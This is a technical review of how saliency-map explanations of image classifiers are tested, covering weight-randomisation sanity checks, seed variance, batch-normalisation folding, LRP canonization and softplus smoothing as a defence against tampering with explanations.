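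For photographs, the experiments used an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and randomised it in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. For small pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST), they used a small convolutional network and a network with only fully connected layers. The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

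They computed rank correlation on both the signed maps and their absolute values. For the ImageNet maps, they added SSIM and a correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of edges in each small block of an image. To calibrate the metrics, they compared plain gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. The average score on each of the four metrics was within 0.002 of zero, so a high score between two maps is unlikely to be due to chance.

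The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as random weights replaced the trained ones, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, however many layers were random. For an X-ray of a child's hand, a trained Inception v4 and the same network with completely random weights produced practically indistinguishable guided backpropagation maps.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, gave mixed results. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the histogram metric still showed some similarity, and a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps after several blocks had been randomised.

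The evidence that Grad-CAM passes is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. In the SSIM results for Inception v3, Grad-CAM has among the highest scores, along with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which fail. The team presumably relied on how the maps looked and on rank correlation, since smooth, coarse maps easily have high SSIM. If SSIM had been the only metric, the experiment would have put Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation in the same class.

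Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could only do by memorising. On new images it did no better than guessing. Its plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on true labels, and its Grad-CAM maps were more fragmented. Its Integrated Gradients maps differed mainly in sign. Guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit, so somebody who looked only at the map might have accepted it as an explanation.

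### How much appears without any learning

Convolution alone can draw the edges of a photograph. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one 3 × 3 filter $w$, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the output at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

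In a patch of plain sky, the filter gives the same output everywhere, so all nine values of $a$ are the same. The gradient is then either zero or the sum of the nine weights, and the map is flat. At the edge of a wing, some of the nine values are on and others are off, so the gradient is different. This happens with almost any filter, including a random one. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that stacked layers behave similarly.

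Multiplying the gradient by the image adds more structure that doesn't come from training. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random vectors, multiplied them by an image, and found that the image's structure dominated the product, especially in images with many zeros.

A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Multiplying a picture that is 80% black, with all other pixels equally bright, by two unrelated sets of random numbers, half of them negative, gives two maps that are zero wherever the picture is black. In absolute value, the black pixels rank lowest in both maps and the bright ones highest, so the rank correlation is 0.98. If the signs are kept, the bright pixels scatter to both ends of the ranking and the correlation is 0. On pictures of this kind, the baseline for comparing two architectures on absolute Integrated Gradients maps could therefore be close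 to 1.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) reports that maps from a ResNet34 with completely random weights did slightly better than smoothed noise on a deletion test, which removes the pixels a map marks as most salient and measures how the class score falls. The paper attributes the difference to the architecture. The photograph probably contributes too, since even a random network's map depends on it and objects tend to have more edges than backgrounds.

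Comparing saliency maps from two untrained networks can directly show how much the maps agree without training. If maps from a trained VGG and a trained ResNet correlate at 0.50, and maps from the same two networks with random weights correlate at 0.45, most of the agreement may have nothing to do with what the networks learned.

### Noise gets the best score

Pure noise gets a lower similarity after randomisation than almost any real saliency method, so low similarity alone doesn't show that a method is good. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) reached this conclusion in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* after noticing that two tests ranked saliency methods in nearly opposite orders. They used a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an EfficientNet-B0 and averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. In cascading randomisation, the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated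 Gradients had lower SSIM than guided backpropagation, so they passed more easily. In an occlusion test, the researchers blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each map and measured the fall in the predicted probability. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the three gradient methods on this test.

Their theorem explains the low SSIM. Take a patch from the map of the trained network, $A$, and the same patch from the map of the randomised network, $B$. Hold the mean of each patch fixed and suppose the expected covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is not negative. Then the absolute value of the expected SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, and it is at most

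$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

The proof splits SSIM into two fractions. The luminance fraction depends only on the means, and its absolute value is at most 1 because $2|\mu_A\mu_B| \le \mu_A^2+\mu_B^2$. The other fraction, $(2\sigma_{AB}+C_2)/(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2)$, grows with the covariance, so among nonnegative covariances it is smallest at zero, where it equals the bound, $C_2/(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2)$. For two maps of uniform noise between 0 and 1, each variance is 1/12, and with the standard constant $C_2 = 0.0009$ the bound is about 0.005. The covariance has to be nonnegative because a slightly negative value, $-C_2/2$, would make SSIM exactly zero.

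The proof uses the expected covariance, not the covariance that software computes in a single window. In an 11 × 11 window, two patches of noise typically have a correlation of about 0.09, positive or negative. These chance correlations cancel over thousands of windows, which is why the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues gave an SSIM of only 0.0003 between gradient maps and noise.

A random number generator that ignored the network would therefore pass the randomisation test almost perfectly. Binder and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise from pixel to pixel, so a plain gradient map can lose nearly all its similarity whether or not the evidence behind the prediction has changed. SSIM alone cannot distinguish a change in that evidence from noise in the gradients.

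Changing the metric doesn't help. Binder and colleagues prove the same result for rank correlation. For MSE, they first divide each map by the square root of its mean squared value, because dividing by the largest value, as Adebayo and colleagues had done, makes the scale depend on one pixel. After this normalisation, two uncorrelated maps with means close to zero have an expected MSE of about 2. In the experiments, plain gradient and Integrated Gradients maps had MSEs close to 2.

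The occlusion results are weaker evidence that guided backpropagation is the better explanation. Blurring the outline of an animal removes a lot of information, while blurring a patch of sky changes almost nothing. A map that only traced edges would therefore still pick effective patches. The comparison does not include a plain edge detector, which could have shown how large this advantage is. Binder and colleagues themselves point out that different ways of altering a region give different measurements.

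Binder and colleagues also cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test if the maps keep their signs. This fits the worked example with the black picture, and it means part of the original result came from taking absolute values.

Researchers still use the test much as they did in 2018. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to a vision transformer named HiT, computes absolute rank and Pearson correlations, and interprets the low similarity as evidence that the maps show which parts of the image the model uses. Maps of random noise would also have low similarity, so the claim needs support from a test of faithfulness.

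### What a randomised network keeps

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should survive partial randomisation to some extent. Suppose the lower layers, $\phi$, keep their trained weights and the upper layers, $g$, receive random weights $\theta_R$:

$$f(x,\theta_R) = g(\phi(x),\theta_R)$$

If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above them cannot either. A faithful map should give that pixel an importance near zero both before and after the weights in the higher layers change, and these shared near-zero values make the two maps more similar.

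The team kept the trained weights of a VGG-16 up to layer 12, randomised all the weights above it with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps. Facial features, hats, the outline of a fish, a flagstick and a golf ball stayed relevant or kept a negative contribution, while a lake, skin and grass stayed irrelevant. A map of the summed activations at layer 12 already had a similar pattern.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential when the weights above them are random. Let one group of $n_L$ activations be at least $K$ times as large as every activation in another group of $n_S$, and draw the weights from a normal distribution around zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group matches or exceeds it is at most

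$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

With $K = 10$ and groups of equal size, that is about 3%. With nine small activations for every large one, it is about 9%. The theorem applies to a single unit, but Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found them low.

Shortcuts preserve even more of the original signal. In a ResNet-34, the team randomised one late convolutional layer and compared the 1,000 class scores before and after. The scores remained clearly correlated because the shortcut carried the earlier signal past the randomised layer. The LRP map also barely changed. The contribution through the shortcut was nearly the same as before, and only the weaker contribution through the random weights changed much. A completely new map would have been wrong here, because the network still computed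 much the same thing.

Randomising one layer changes a ResNet less than it changes a VGG, because a VGG has no shortcuts. This difference alone can make the same saliency method look more stable on the ResNet.

None of this fully accounts for guided backpropagation in the 2018 experiments. At the last step of the cascade, every layer is random, so no trained $\phi$ remains. A map that still looks the same must come from the photograph and the architecture. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the parameters should alter the explanation. They recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check for whether the weights have an effect, and object to using it to rank the methods that pass.

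The result can also depend on the task. In an ordinary photograph, the object usually contains both the evidence for the label and many of the edges, so a map that highlights the object could reflect either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes training sets in which each picture has more than one object. One network learned to name the shape, another learned to name the digit, and a third had random weights. With both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, the trained networks' maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the random network's map. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on learned weights in at least some tasks, and the claim that it is only an edge detector is too strong.

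### A threshold of 0.99

Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for deciding whether a map has changed. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, proposed an SSIM threshold of 0.99. A method counts as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings SSIM below the threshold. They define sensitivity as 1 minus SSIM, average it over all layers and images, and pass a method if its average is at least 0.01.

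The threshold comes from a 2004 study in which people rated the similarity of photographs. On its scale, 0.99 or more is "excellent", 0.95 to 0.99 is "good", and 0.88 to 0.95 is "fair". A method whose maps still have a similarity of 0.97 after randomisation would pass, although that counts as "good" similarity on this scale. Sriram and Conati deliberately chose a lenient threshold because they wanted to detect any change at all, and they say other uses may need a different one.

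Because saliency maps have large empty areas, an SSIM threshold of 0.99 can flag invisible changes and miss large ones. Raising an empty background from 0 to 0.002 gives an SSIM of 0.96, which counts as a change under the proposed rule, even though the difference is less than one grey level on an ordinary screen. The earlier pair of 224 × 224 maps each mark one square, in positions far apart. If the squares measure 5 × 5 pixels instead of 20 × 20, SSIM is at least 0.991, so the rule does not count the move across the image as a change.

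Averaging weakens the criterion further. The study uses 17 randomised versions of Inception v3. A map that lost all similarity when one layer was randomised, but stayed identical for the other 16, would have an average sensitivity of 0.06, six times the passing threshold. A map would also pass if it changed completely on 9 of the 900 test images and not at all on the rest.

The bar was so low that all seven methods, including guided backpropagation, passed on all five architectures. Guided backpropagation was less sensitive on VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50 than on InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2. LIME scored 1.0 on ResNet50, the highest possible score, though part of that may come from its random sampling.

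Sriram and Conati offer a possible reason for the difference from the 2018 results. They write that Adebayo referred them to a 2020 paper in which Sixt and colleagues reported that the original code for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM was faulty. If so, the complete lack of change in the first experiments may be exaggerated. The weaker finding, that guided backpropagation changes less than the plain gradient, doesn't depend on that code alone, because Binder and colleagues also found it on three other networks.

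### Training the same network again

Unlike a network with random weights, which nobody would use, a retrained copy is a realistic alternative to the base model, because training could just as well have produced the copy. Training uses random numbers to choose the starting weights, the order of the images and the units that dropout switches off at each step. Different random numbers lead to different weights and usually to a somewhat different function with about the same accuracy.

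*Agree to Disagree* (2021) tested the consistency of explanations on chest X-rays by changing the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout while keeping the architecture the same. The average consistency was about 33%. Kernel methods, an older family of classifiers without layers, reached 94%.

The study's percentages depend on how well a further classifier can tell which network an explanation came from, with lower consistency when the task is easier. They do not measure how similar one map is to another. A classifier could separate two networks' maps perfectly if one network's maps were always slightly brighter in a corner, even if each pair had a correlation of 0.99. It would fail, and consistency would be high, if the networks disagreed on every image but produced the same overall mix of patterns. The 33% is good evidence that training affects the maps in a recognisable way,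 but it does not show how far the highlighted regions moved.

*Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) studies the maps of image classifiers that differed in their training randomness. The gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels fluctuated considerably between networks. The paper also examines Grad-CAM, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, along with DeepLIFT and SHAP, two methods that divide the output among the pixels relative to a baseline. The amount of noise varied by method, but with every method, two networks could still attribute a prediction to qualitatively different features of the image. Smoothing over noisy inputs, as SmoothGrad does, evidently does not remove all the variation between training runs.

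Averaging the maps of many networks can remove it, and Woerl and colleagues recommend this for people who use a classifier to study the data. In a related experiment, they used the gradients of 20 networks together to generate pictures, and found that the features looked more complete than with one network. The gain can be estimated if each map consists of a part common to all runs and independent noise. When single maps correlate at $r$, averages over two separate groups of $n$ networks correlate at

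$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

For $r = 0.2$ and $n = 20$, this gives 0.83. However, the averaged map describes the ensemble of 20 networks, because the average of their gradients is the gradient of their average class score. It may therefore mark features that the deployed network does not use.

The differences between some networks' maps may also not be independent noise. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports vision transformers trained on the same data with three seeds per configuration. In one configuration, each seed led to a different outcome, which the paper calls aligned explainability, inverted explainability and unexplainability. If, as the names suggest, an inverted network's map is high where an aligned network's map is low, averaging the two would cancel the pattern instead of sharpening it. Three seeds per configuration are enough to show that such splits happen,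 but too few to show how often.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, vary the training images instead of the seed. They divide the data into $k$ parts and train $k$ networks, each without one of the parts. With five parts, any two networks share 60% of the data. For every image, they take the map from the network trained without it and measure its distance $\delta$ to the map from each network trained on it. They put the distance in the set $S^{=}$ if both networks classify the image correctly, put it in $S^{\neq}$ if only one does, and discard it if neither does.

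Mean generalizability, MeGe, summarises the set in which both networks are correct:

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{|S^{=}|}\sum_{\delta\in S^{=}}\delta\right)^{-1}$$

Identical maps score 1. If the distance is 1 minus a correlation, unrelated maps score 0.5 rather than 0, and maps with an average correlation of 0.6 score 0.71.

A method that always marked the centre of the image would have a perfect MeGe, so Fel and colleagues add relative consistency (ReCo). It measures how well a single distance threshold can separate the pairs in $S^{=}$, which should be close, from the pairs in $S^{\neq}$, which should be far apart. The centre-marking method gives every pair a distance of zero, so no threshold can separate the two sets and its ReCo is as low as possible.

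ReCo assumes that networks that make different predictions should also have different saliency maps, which is not always true. Two networks can use the same dog's face to predict different breeds, and then similar maps would be correct. A low ReCo score is therefore a reason to examine a method more closely, but it does not prove that the method is bad.

Fel and colleagues also found that 1-Lipschitz networks, which limit how fast the output can change with the input, had higher MeGe and ReCo than common networks at similar accuracy. Some architectures therefore give more repeatable maps than others, and a score measured on one architecture cannot be applied to another.

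Saliency results averaged over many images can vary less between training runs than the individual maps do. *CASE* (2025) retrained a DenseNet-201 with five seeds on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and ranked saliency methods by how much their maps change when the class being explained changes. The ranking was consistent across seeds. One training run may therefore be enough to choose a method for that network, but not to interpret a single image.

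The largest study of this kind, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), is on text classification. For each dataset, it uses 200 fine-tuned copies of a language model that differ only in the seed. It keeps the copies whose accuracy does not differ significantly and the texts on which they all predict the same label, then compares their LRP explanations, which involve no random sampling. Two hundred copies make up to 19,900 pairs, enough to show a distribution of similarities. As with images, keeping only the texts on which all copies agree probably favours easy cases.

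### Reading a score between two trained networks

Saliency maps can vary between training runs because the saliency method is erratic or because the networks learned to use different evidence. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so if they differ between two runs, the functions differ too. That difference may still consist only of tiny slopes that hardly affect the scores for realistic images. Covering the regions where two maps disagree and measuring both networks' scores would help to tell these cases apart, although the networks may respond to the alteration itself as well as to the missing content.

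Whatever its source, this variation limits how similar maps from two architectures can be. Suppose again that each map is a pattern typical of its architecture plus independent variation from the training run. If maps from separately trained networks of architecture $A$ correlate at $r_A$, and those of architecture $B$ at $r_B$, the expected correlation between the architectures is

$$r_{AB} = \rho\,\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}$$

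where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two typical patterns. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, use a similar square root to limit how well a network can be expected to predict human ratings. With $r_A = 0.6$ and $r_B = 0.5$, the correlation between architectures cannot exceed about 0.55 on average, even if the typical patterns are identical. A measured 0.55 would then be no evidence of an architectural difference at all. A measured 0.30 would be, since it implies a $\rho$ of about 0.55.

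The retrained copies must repeat all the training that differs between the models being compared. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten variants per architecture on top of frozen layers and found that the maps were mostly stable within an architecture. But the variants shared most of their weights, so this result does not show how much the maps would change after complete retraining. A pruned network that was trained for another round also inherits most of its weights from the base model, so it should be compared with the unpruned base model after the same extra round. Copies trained from scratch would overstate the variation from retraining and could hide an effect of the pruning.

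## Rewriting layers while keeping the function

When engineers rewrite a network's layers without changing its output for any image, any difference between the old and new saliency maps comes from the saliency method or its settings.

### One function, two networks

Sundararajan and colleagues base implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same map, on the meaning of attribution. To attribute an output is to divide the credit for it among the inputs, and this definition makes no reference to how a network computes the output. Their example has two small networks with two inputs each:

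$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Networks $f$ and $g$ compute the same function, although $f$ subtracts 1 after applying ReLU to $x_1$ and $g$ subtracts it before. If $x_1$ is at least 1, both orders give $x_1 - 1$. If $x_1$ is below 1, the sum inside the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both output 0.

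Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients follows the path $(3\alpha, \alpha)$, where the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$. The gradient is zero for the first half of the path and (1, −1) for the second half. For both networks, the attributions are therefore $3 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$ for $x_1$ and $-1 \times \tfrac12 = -0.5$ for $x_2$.

DeepLIFT uses ratios of changes instead of gradients. Under its rescale rule, a ReLU's multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured between the baseline and the example being explained. In $f$, the sum entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is ½. The inner ReLUs pass on changes of 3 and 1 in full, so the attributions are 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. In $g$, the sum entering the outer ReLU rises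 from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The inner ReLU for $x_1$ turns a rise of 3 into a rise of 2, and the attributions are 2 and −1.

The subtracted 1 lowers the output by 1 in both networks. DeepLIFT spreads that reduction over both inputs in $f$ but assigns it to $x_1$ alone in $g$. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute this to the chain rule failing for ratios of changes. The inequality they print doesn't quite show this, because with one intermediate quantity the changes cancel and the two sides are equal. The rule fails when several inputs feed into one unit, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do in the outer ReLU.

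| Method | $x_1, x_2$ in $f$ | $x_1, x_2$ in $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, basic rule without constants | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, basic rule with constants | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The LRP rows differ in whether the rule's denominator includes the constant −1. Without the constant, the inputs in $f$ contribute 3 and −1 to a sum of 2 and get 3/2 and −1/2 of the output, while in $g$ they get 2 and −1. Including it makes both networks give 3 and −1, which is the gradient multiplied by the input. The basic rule with constants equals gradient times input for ReLU networks in general, so it depends only on the function. The rules that practitioners usually prefer, such as the $z^+$ rule, which keeps only positive weights, can give different results for networks that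 compute the same function.

Guided backpropagation gives $f$ and $g$ the same wrong attributions. For a fixed $x_1$ above 1, the output falls steadily as $x_2$ rises from 0 to $x_1 - 1$, yet $x_2$ gets zero because the method blocks the negative signal at the ReLU around $x_2$. The attributions also match only by accident. Pixel values are never negative, so an engineer could delete that ReLU from one network without changing its output for any image. In that network, $x_2$ would then get −1 because nothing would block the signal.

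*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) counts SHAP among the methods that satisfy the requirement. LIME also satisfies it, apart from its random sampling. But methods that satisfy it can still give different attributions. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. A method that adds the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other.

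### A baseline that moves with the layers

Even Integrated Gradients can give a different map after an exact rewrite if its baseline changes by accident. Networks for photographs usually take normalised pixels, which software produces by subtracting an average and dividing by a typical spread. An engineer can build this step into the first convolution so that the altered model takes raw pixels. If the baseline is still all zeros, it then changes from a grey image to a black one. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) use zeros after normalisation as their baseline and note that this is a grey image for their ImageNet models.

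Suppose a class score depends on one pixel $p$ through $2(p - 0.5)/0.25$, and the pixel is mid-grey, $p = 0.5$. The normalised value is 0, the same as the baseline, so the pixel gets an attribution of 0. After the rewrite, the score is $8p - 4$ and the all-zero baseline is black, so the same pixel gets an attribution of $8 \times 0.5 = 4$. Using a baseline of 0.5 for the raw pixels restores the old map.

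Kindermans and others used the same effect in an earlier test. As Dombrowski and colleagues describe it, the test adds a constant shift to the images and changes the first layer to subtract it. The outputs stay exactly the same, but some saliency methods attribute relevance to the shifted pixels. Plain gradients don't change, because adding a constant to a pixel doesn't alter the slope.

### Folding batch normalisation

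The most common exact rewrite removes batch normalisation layers. Such a layer rescales each feature map, which helps training. During training it computes the average and spread from the current batch of images, but afterwards it uses constants, as *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) sets out. For a value $z$ in one feature map, the output is

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

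where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the stored average and spread, and training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If the preceding convolution computes $z = Wx + b$, a new convolution can do the work of both layers:

$$W' = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}W, \qquad b' = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}(b-\mu) + \beta$$

With a single weight $W = 2$, $b = 1$, $\mu = 3$, $\sigma = 2$, $\gamma = 4$ and $\beta = -1$, the merged layer has weight 4 and constant −5. For $x = 3$, the original two layers compute $z = 7$ and then $y = 7$. The merged layer computes $12 - 5 = 7$.

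Folding also leaves the slope unchanged. Backpropagation multiplies by $\gamma/\sigma = 2$ and $W = 2$ in the original pair of layers, and by a single weight of 4 in the merged layer. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients therefore stay the same, apart from rounding. Rounding can occasionally switch a ReLU on or off if its input is almost zero, but a large change in an Integrated Gradients map after folding suggests a mistake in the conversion.

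Merging a normalisation layer into the convolution before it can change LRP maps a great deal, because the layer's scale $\gamma$ can be negative. Suppose a convolution computes $z = x_1 - x_2$ for the input (1, 2), and a normalisation layer with $\gamma = -1$, $\mu = \beta = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ turns $z = -1$ into $y = 1$. If LRP passes the relevance through the normalisation layer unchanged and then applies the $z^+$ rule to the convolution, all the relevance goes to $x_1$, the only input with a positive weight, even though $x_1$ lowers the output $y$. The merged layer computes $y = -x_1 + x_2$, so the same rule gives all the relevance to $x_2$, which raises $y$. The gradient of $y$ is (−1, 1) both before and after merging.

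The constants also affect the relevance scores. Suppose a unit computes $z = x_1 + x_2$ for the input (1, 1), and a normalisation layer then subtracts 1, so $y = 1$. If the relevance passes through the normalisation layer unchanged, each pixel gets 0.5. In the merged layer, the basic rule with constants assigns 1 to each pixel and −1 to the constant, so each pixel's relevance doubles. In a full network, the scaling factor differs from unit to unit, so folding changes the pattern of the map as well as its strength.

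Folding doesn't change an LRP map if $\gamma$ is positive, relevance passes straight through the normalisation layer, and the LRP rule leaves out constants. This is because multiplying all of a unit's weights by the same positive number doesn't alter any input's share of the relevance. How much folding changes an LRP map therefore depends on the trained values of $\gamma$ and on details of the software, and a similarity score from one network is weak evidence about another.

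### Canonization

Many people who use LRP rewrite the network into a standard form before they compute a map, which they call canonization. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) describes Zennit, a toolbox that does this automatically. In the paper's example, Zennit merges the batch normalisation layers of a VGG16 into adjacent linear layers before applying a set of LRP rules. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) also merges these layers, and mentions replacing them with 1 × 1 convolutions as another option. With that option, the $z^+$ rule would fail on the example with $\gamma = -1$. The convolution would have a single negative weight and no positive ones, so the rule would divide zero by zero.

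Early support for canonization was only qualitative. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) reports a quantitative benefit for LRP-style maps of VGG-16 and ResNet18 networks with batch normalisation. The original and canonized networks compute the same function, so a better score for the canonized one is evidence that the propagation rules suit its layers better, not that the network has become easier to explain.

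In VGG and ResNet, merging a normalisation layer into the convolution before it is easy, because each convolution feeds its own normalisation layer. In a DenseNet, many later blocks reuse the output of one convolution, and each has a normalisation layer with its own constants, so no single change to that convolution can account for all of them. Merging a normalisation layer into the next convolution doesn't work either, because a ReLU stands between them. DenseNets therefore need a more elaborate restructuring.

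Normalisation after the ReLU poses a smaller problem. It can merge only into the next convolution, and convolutions usually add a rim of zeros around their input. In the base model, these zeros are added after normalisation. In the merged model, the normalisation's shift becomes part of the convolution's constant, so it also applies to the rim and changes the outputs near the border. The rewrite is then exact only if the software instead fills the rim with the value that normalisation would have turned into zero.

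Canonization cannot make LRP implementation invariant. Networks $f$ and $g$ contain only weighted sums and ReLUs, with no batch normalisation to merge, but LRP's basic rule without constants still gives them different maps. Canonization also has no effect on plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. It can help when comparing a base model with a deployed model that has merged layers, because canonizing the base model before running LRP removes the difference that merging alone would cause.

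### When Grad-CAM's layer changes

Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of one layer, so a rewrite that alters that layer's output can change the saliency map. Folding normalisation into the convolution usually doesn't change it, because most users read the feature maps after the ReLU that follows normalisation, and those are the same in both networks. The map can change when software selects the convolution by name, because that layer outputs the feature maps $A^k$ before folding and the normalised maps $\hat A^k = \gamma_k(A^k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k + \beta_k$ after it.

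The two maps turn out to be closely related. Let $\hat w_k$ be the averaged gradient for the normalised feature map. By the chain rule, the averaged gradient for the original one is $\hat w_k\gamma_k/\sigma_k$, so

$$\sum_k \hat w_k \hat A^k = \sum_k \hat w_k\frac{\gamma_k}{\sigma_k}A^k + \sum_k \hat w_k\Big(\beta_k - \frac{\gamma_k\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\Big)$$

The last sum is the same for every cell, so before Grad-CAM's final ReLU, folding only shifts the whole map by a constant. The ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so the shift can change which cells remain. If four cells have the values −1, 1, 2 and 5 before the ReLU and the constant is −2, the final map changes from (0, 1, 2, 5) to (0, 0, 0, 3). The peak stays in place, but two other cells drop to zero, and the Pearson correlation between the two maps is 0.93. With a constant of −5 or lower, the altered model's map would be empty.

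Replacing the fully connected layers of a VGG with equivalent convolutions has a more drastic effect. The filters in the first new convolution cover the whole 7 × 7 grid below it, so each outputs a single value. Software that automatically picks the last convolutional layer would then produce a Grad-CAM map with one value for the entire image. The user has to select the original last convolutional layer instead.

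### The same output on every photograph

Implementation invariance applies only to networks that give equal outputs for all inputs, including unrealistic images. Networks whose outputs match only on realistic images can have completely different gradients. Dombrowski and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered a model so that its output stayed the same on realistic data while its saliency maps matched an arbitrary target.

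If the top left pixel is black (0) in every image of a data set, adding 1,000 times that pixel's value to the class score doesn't change the output for any of the images. It does raise the gradient at that pixel by 1,000, and after min-max normalisation the rest of the map is nearly black. The map correctly shows that brightening the pixel would change the altered model's score, but it is useless for understanding how the model classifies the images in the data set. Comparing outputs on a validation set can't rule out such a case, so matching outputs don't prove that two networks should have the same maps.

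### Softplus in place of ReLU

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big)$$

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$, while the slope of softplus rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over an interval of about $4.4/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ gives a sharper bend. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the constant in batch normalisation.) The two functions differ most at $x = 0$, by $(\log 2)/\beta$, which is about 0.07 for $\beta = 10$ and 0.69 for $\beta = 1$.

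Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used the replacement to defend saliency maps against tampering. They first showed how easy tampering is by taking random pairs of ImageNet photographs and making hard-to-see changes to one until its map resembled the other's. On 100 images per saliency method, with a VGG-16, no predicted class changed, and the class probabilities typically moved by about 0.001. The attack worked on plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution. Results were comparable with a ResNet-18, an AlexNet and a DenseNet-121.

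They trace this to curvature. All images for which the network gives a class the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. An image can cross an edge with a tiny step, and the gradient then jumps to a new direction while the score stays constant. Softplus rounds the edges. For two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface,

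$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \le \beta\,C\,d(p,p_0)$$

where $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. Halving $\beta$ halves the limit. The distance along a crumpled surface can be much longer than the straight line, so even two images that look the same may have quite different maps.

The defence, which they call β-smoothing, leaves the deployed ReLU network unchanged and replaces its ReLUs with softplus only when computing the map. A $\beta$ around 1 worked well. As they lowered $\beta$, the maps of the altered photographs came to resemble the original maps again instead of the target, for all the methods they considered. For a network with one layer, they prove that β-smoothing gives the same result as SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies and bell-shaped noise close to Gaussian. A ReLU that is on in 70% of the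 noisy copies has an average slope of 0.7, and softplus gives that slope directly. For deeper networks, they only observed that the maps look similar. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

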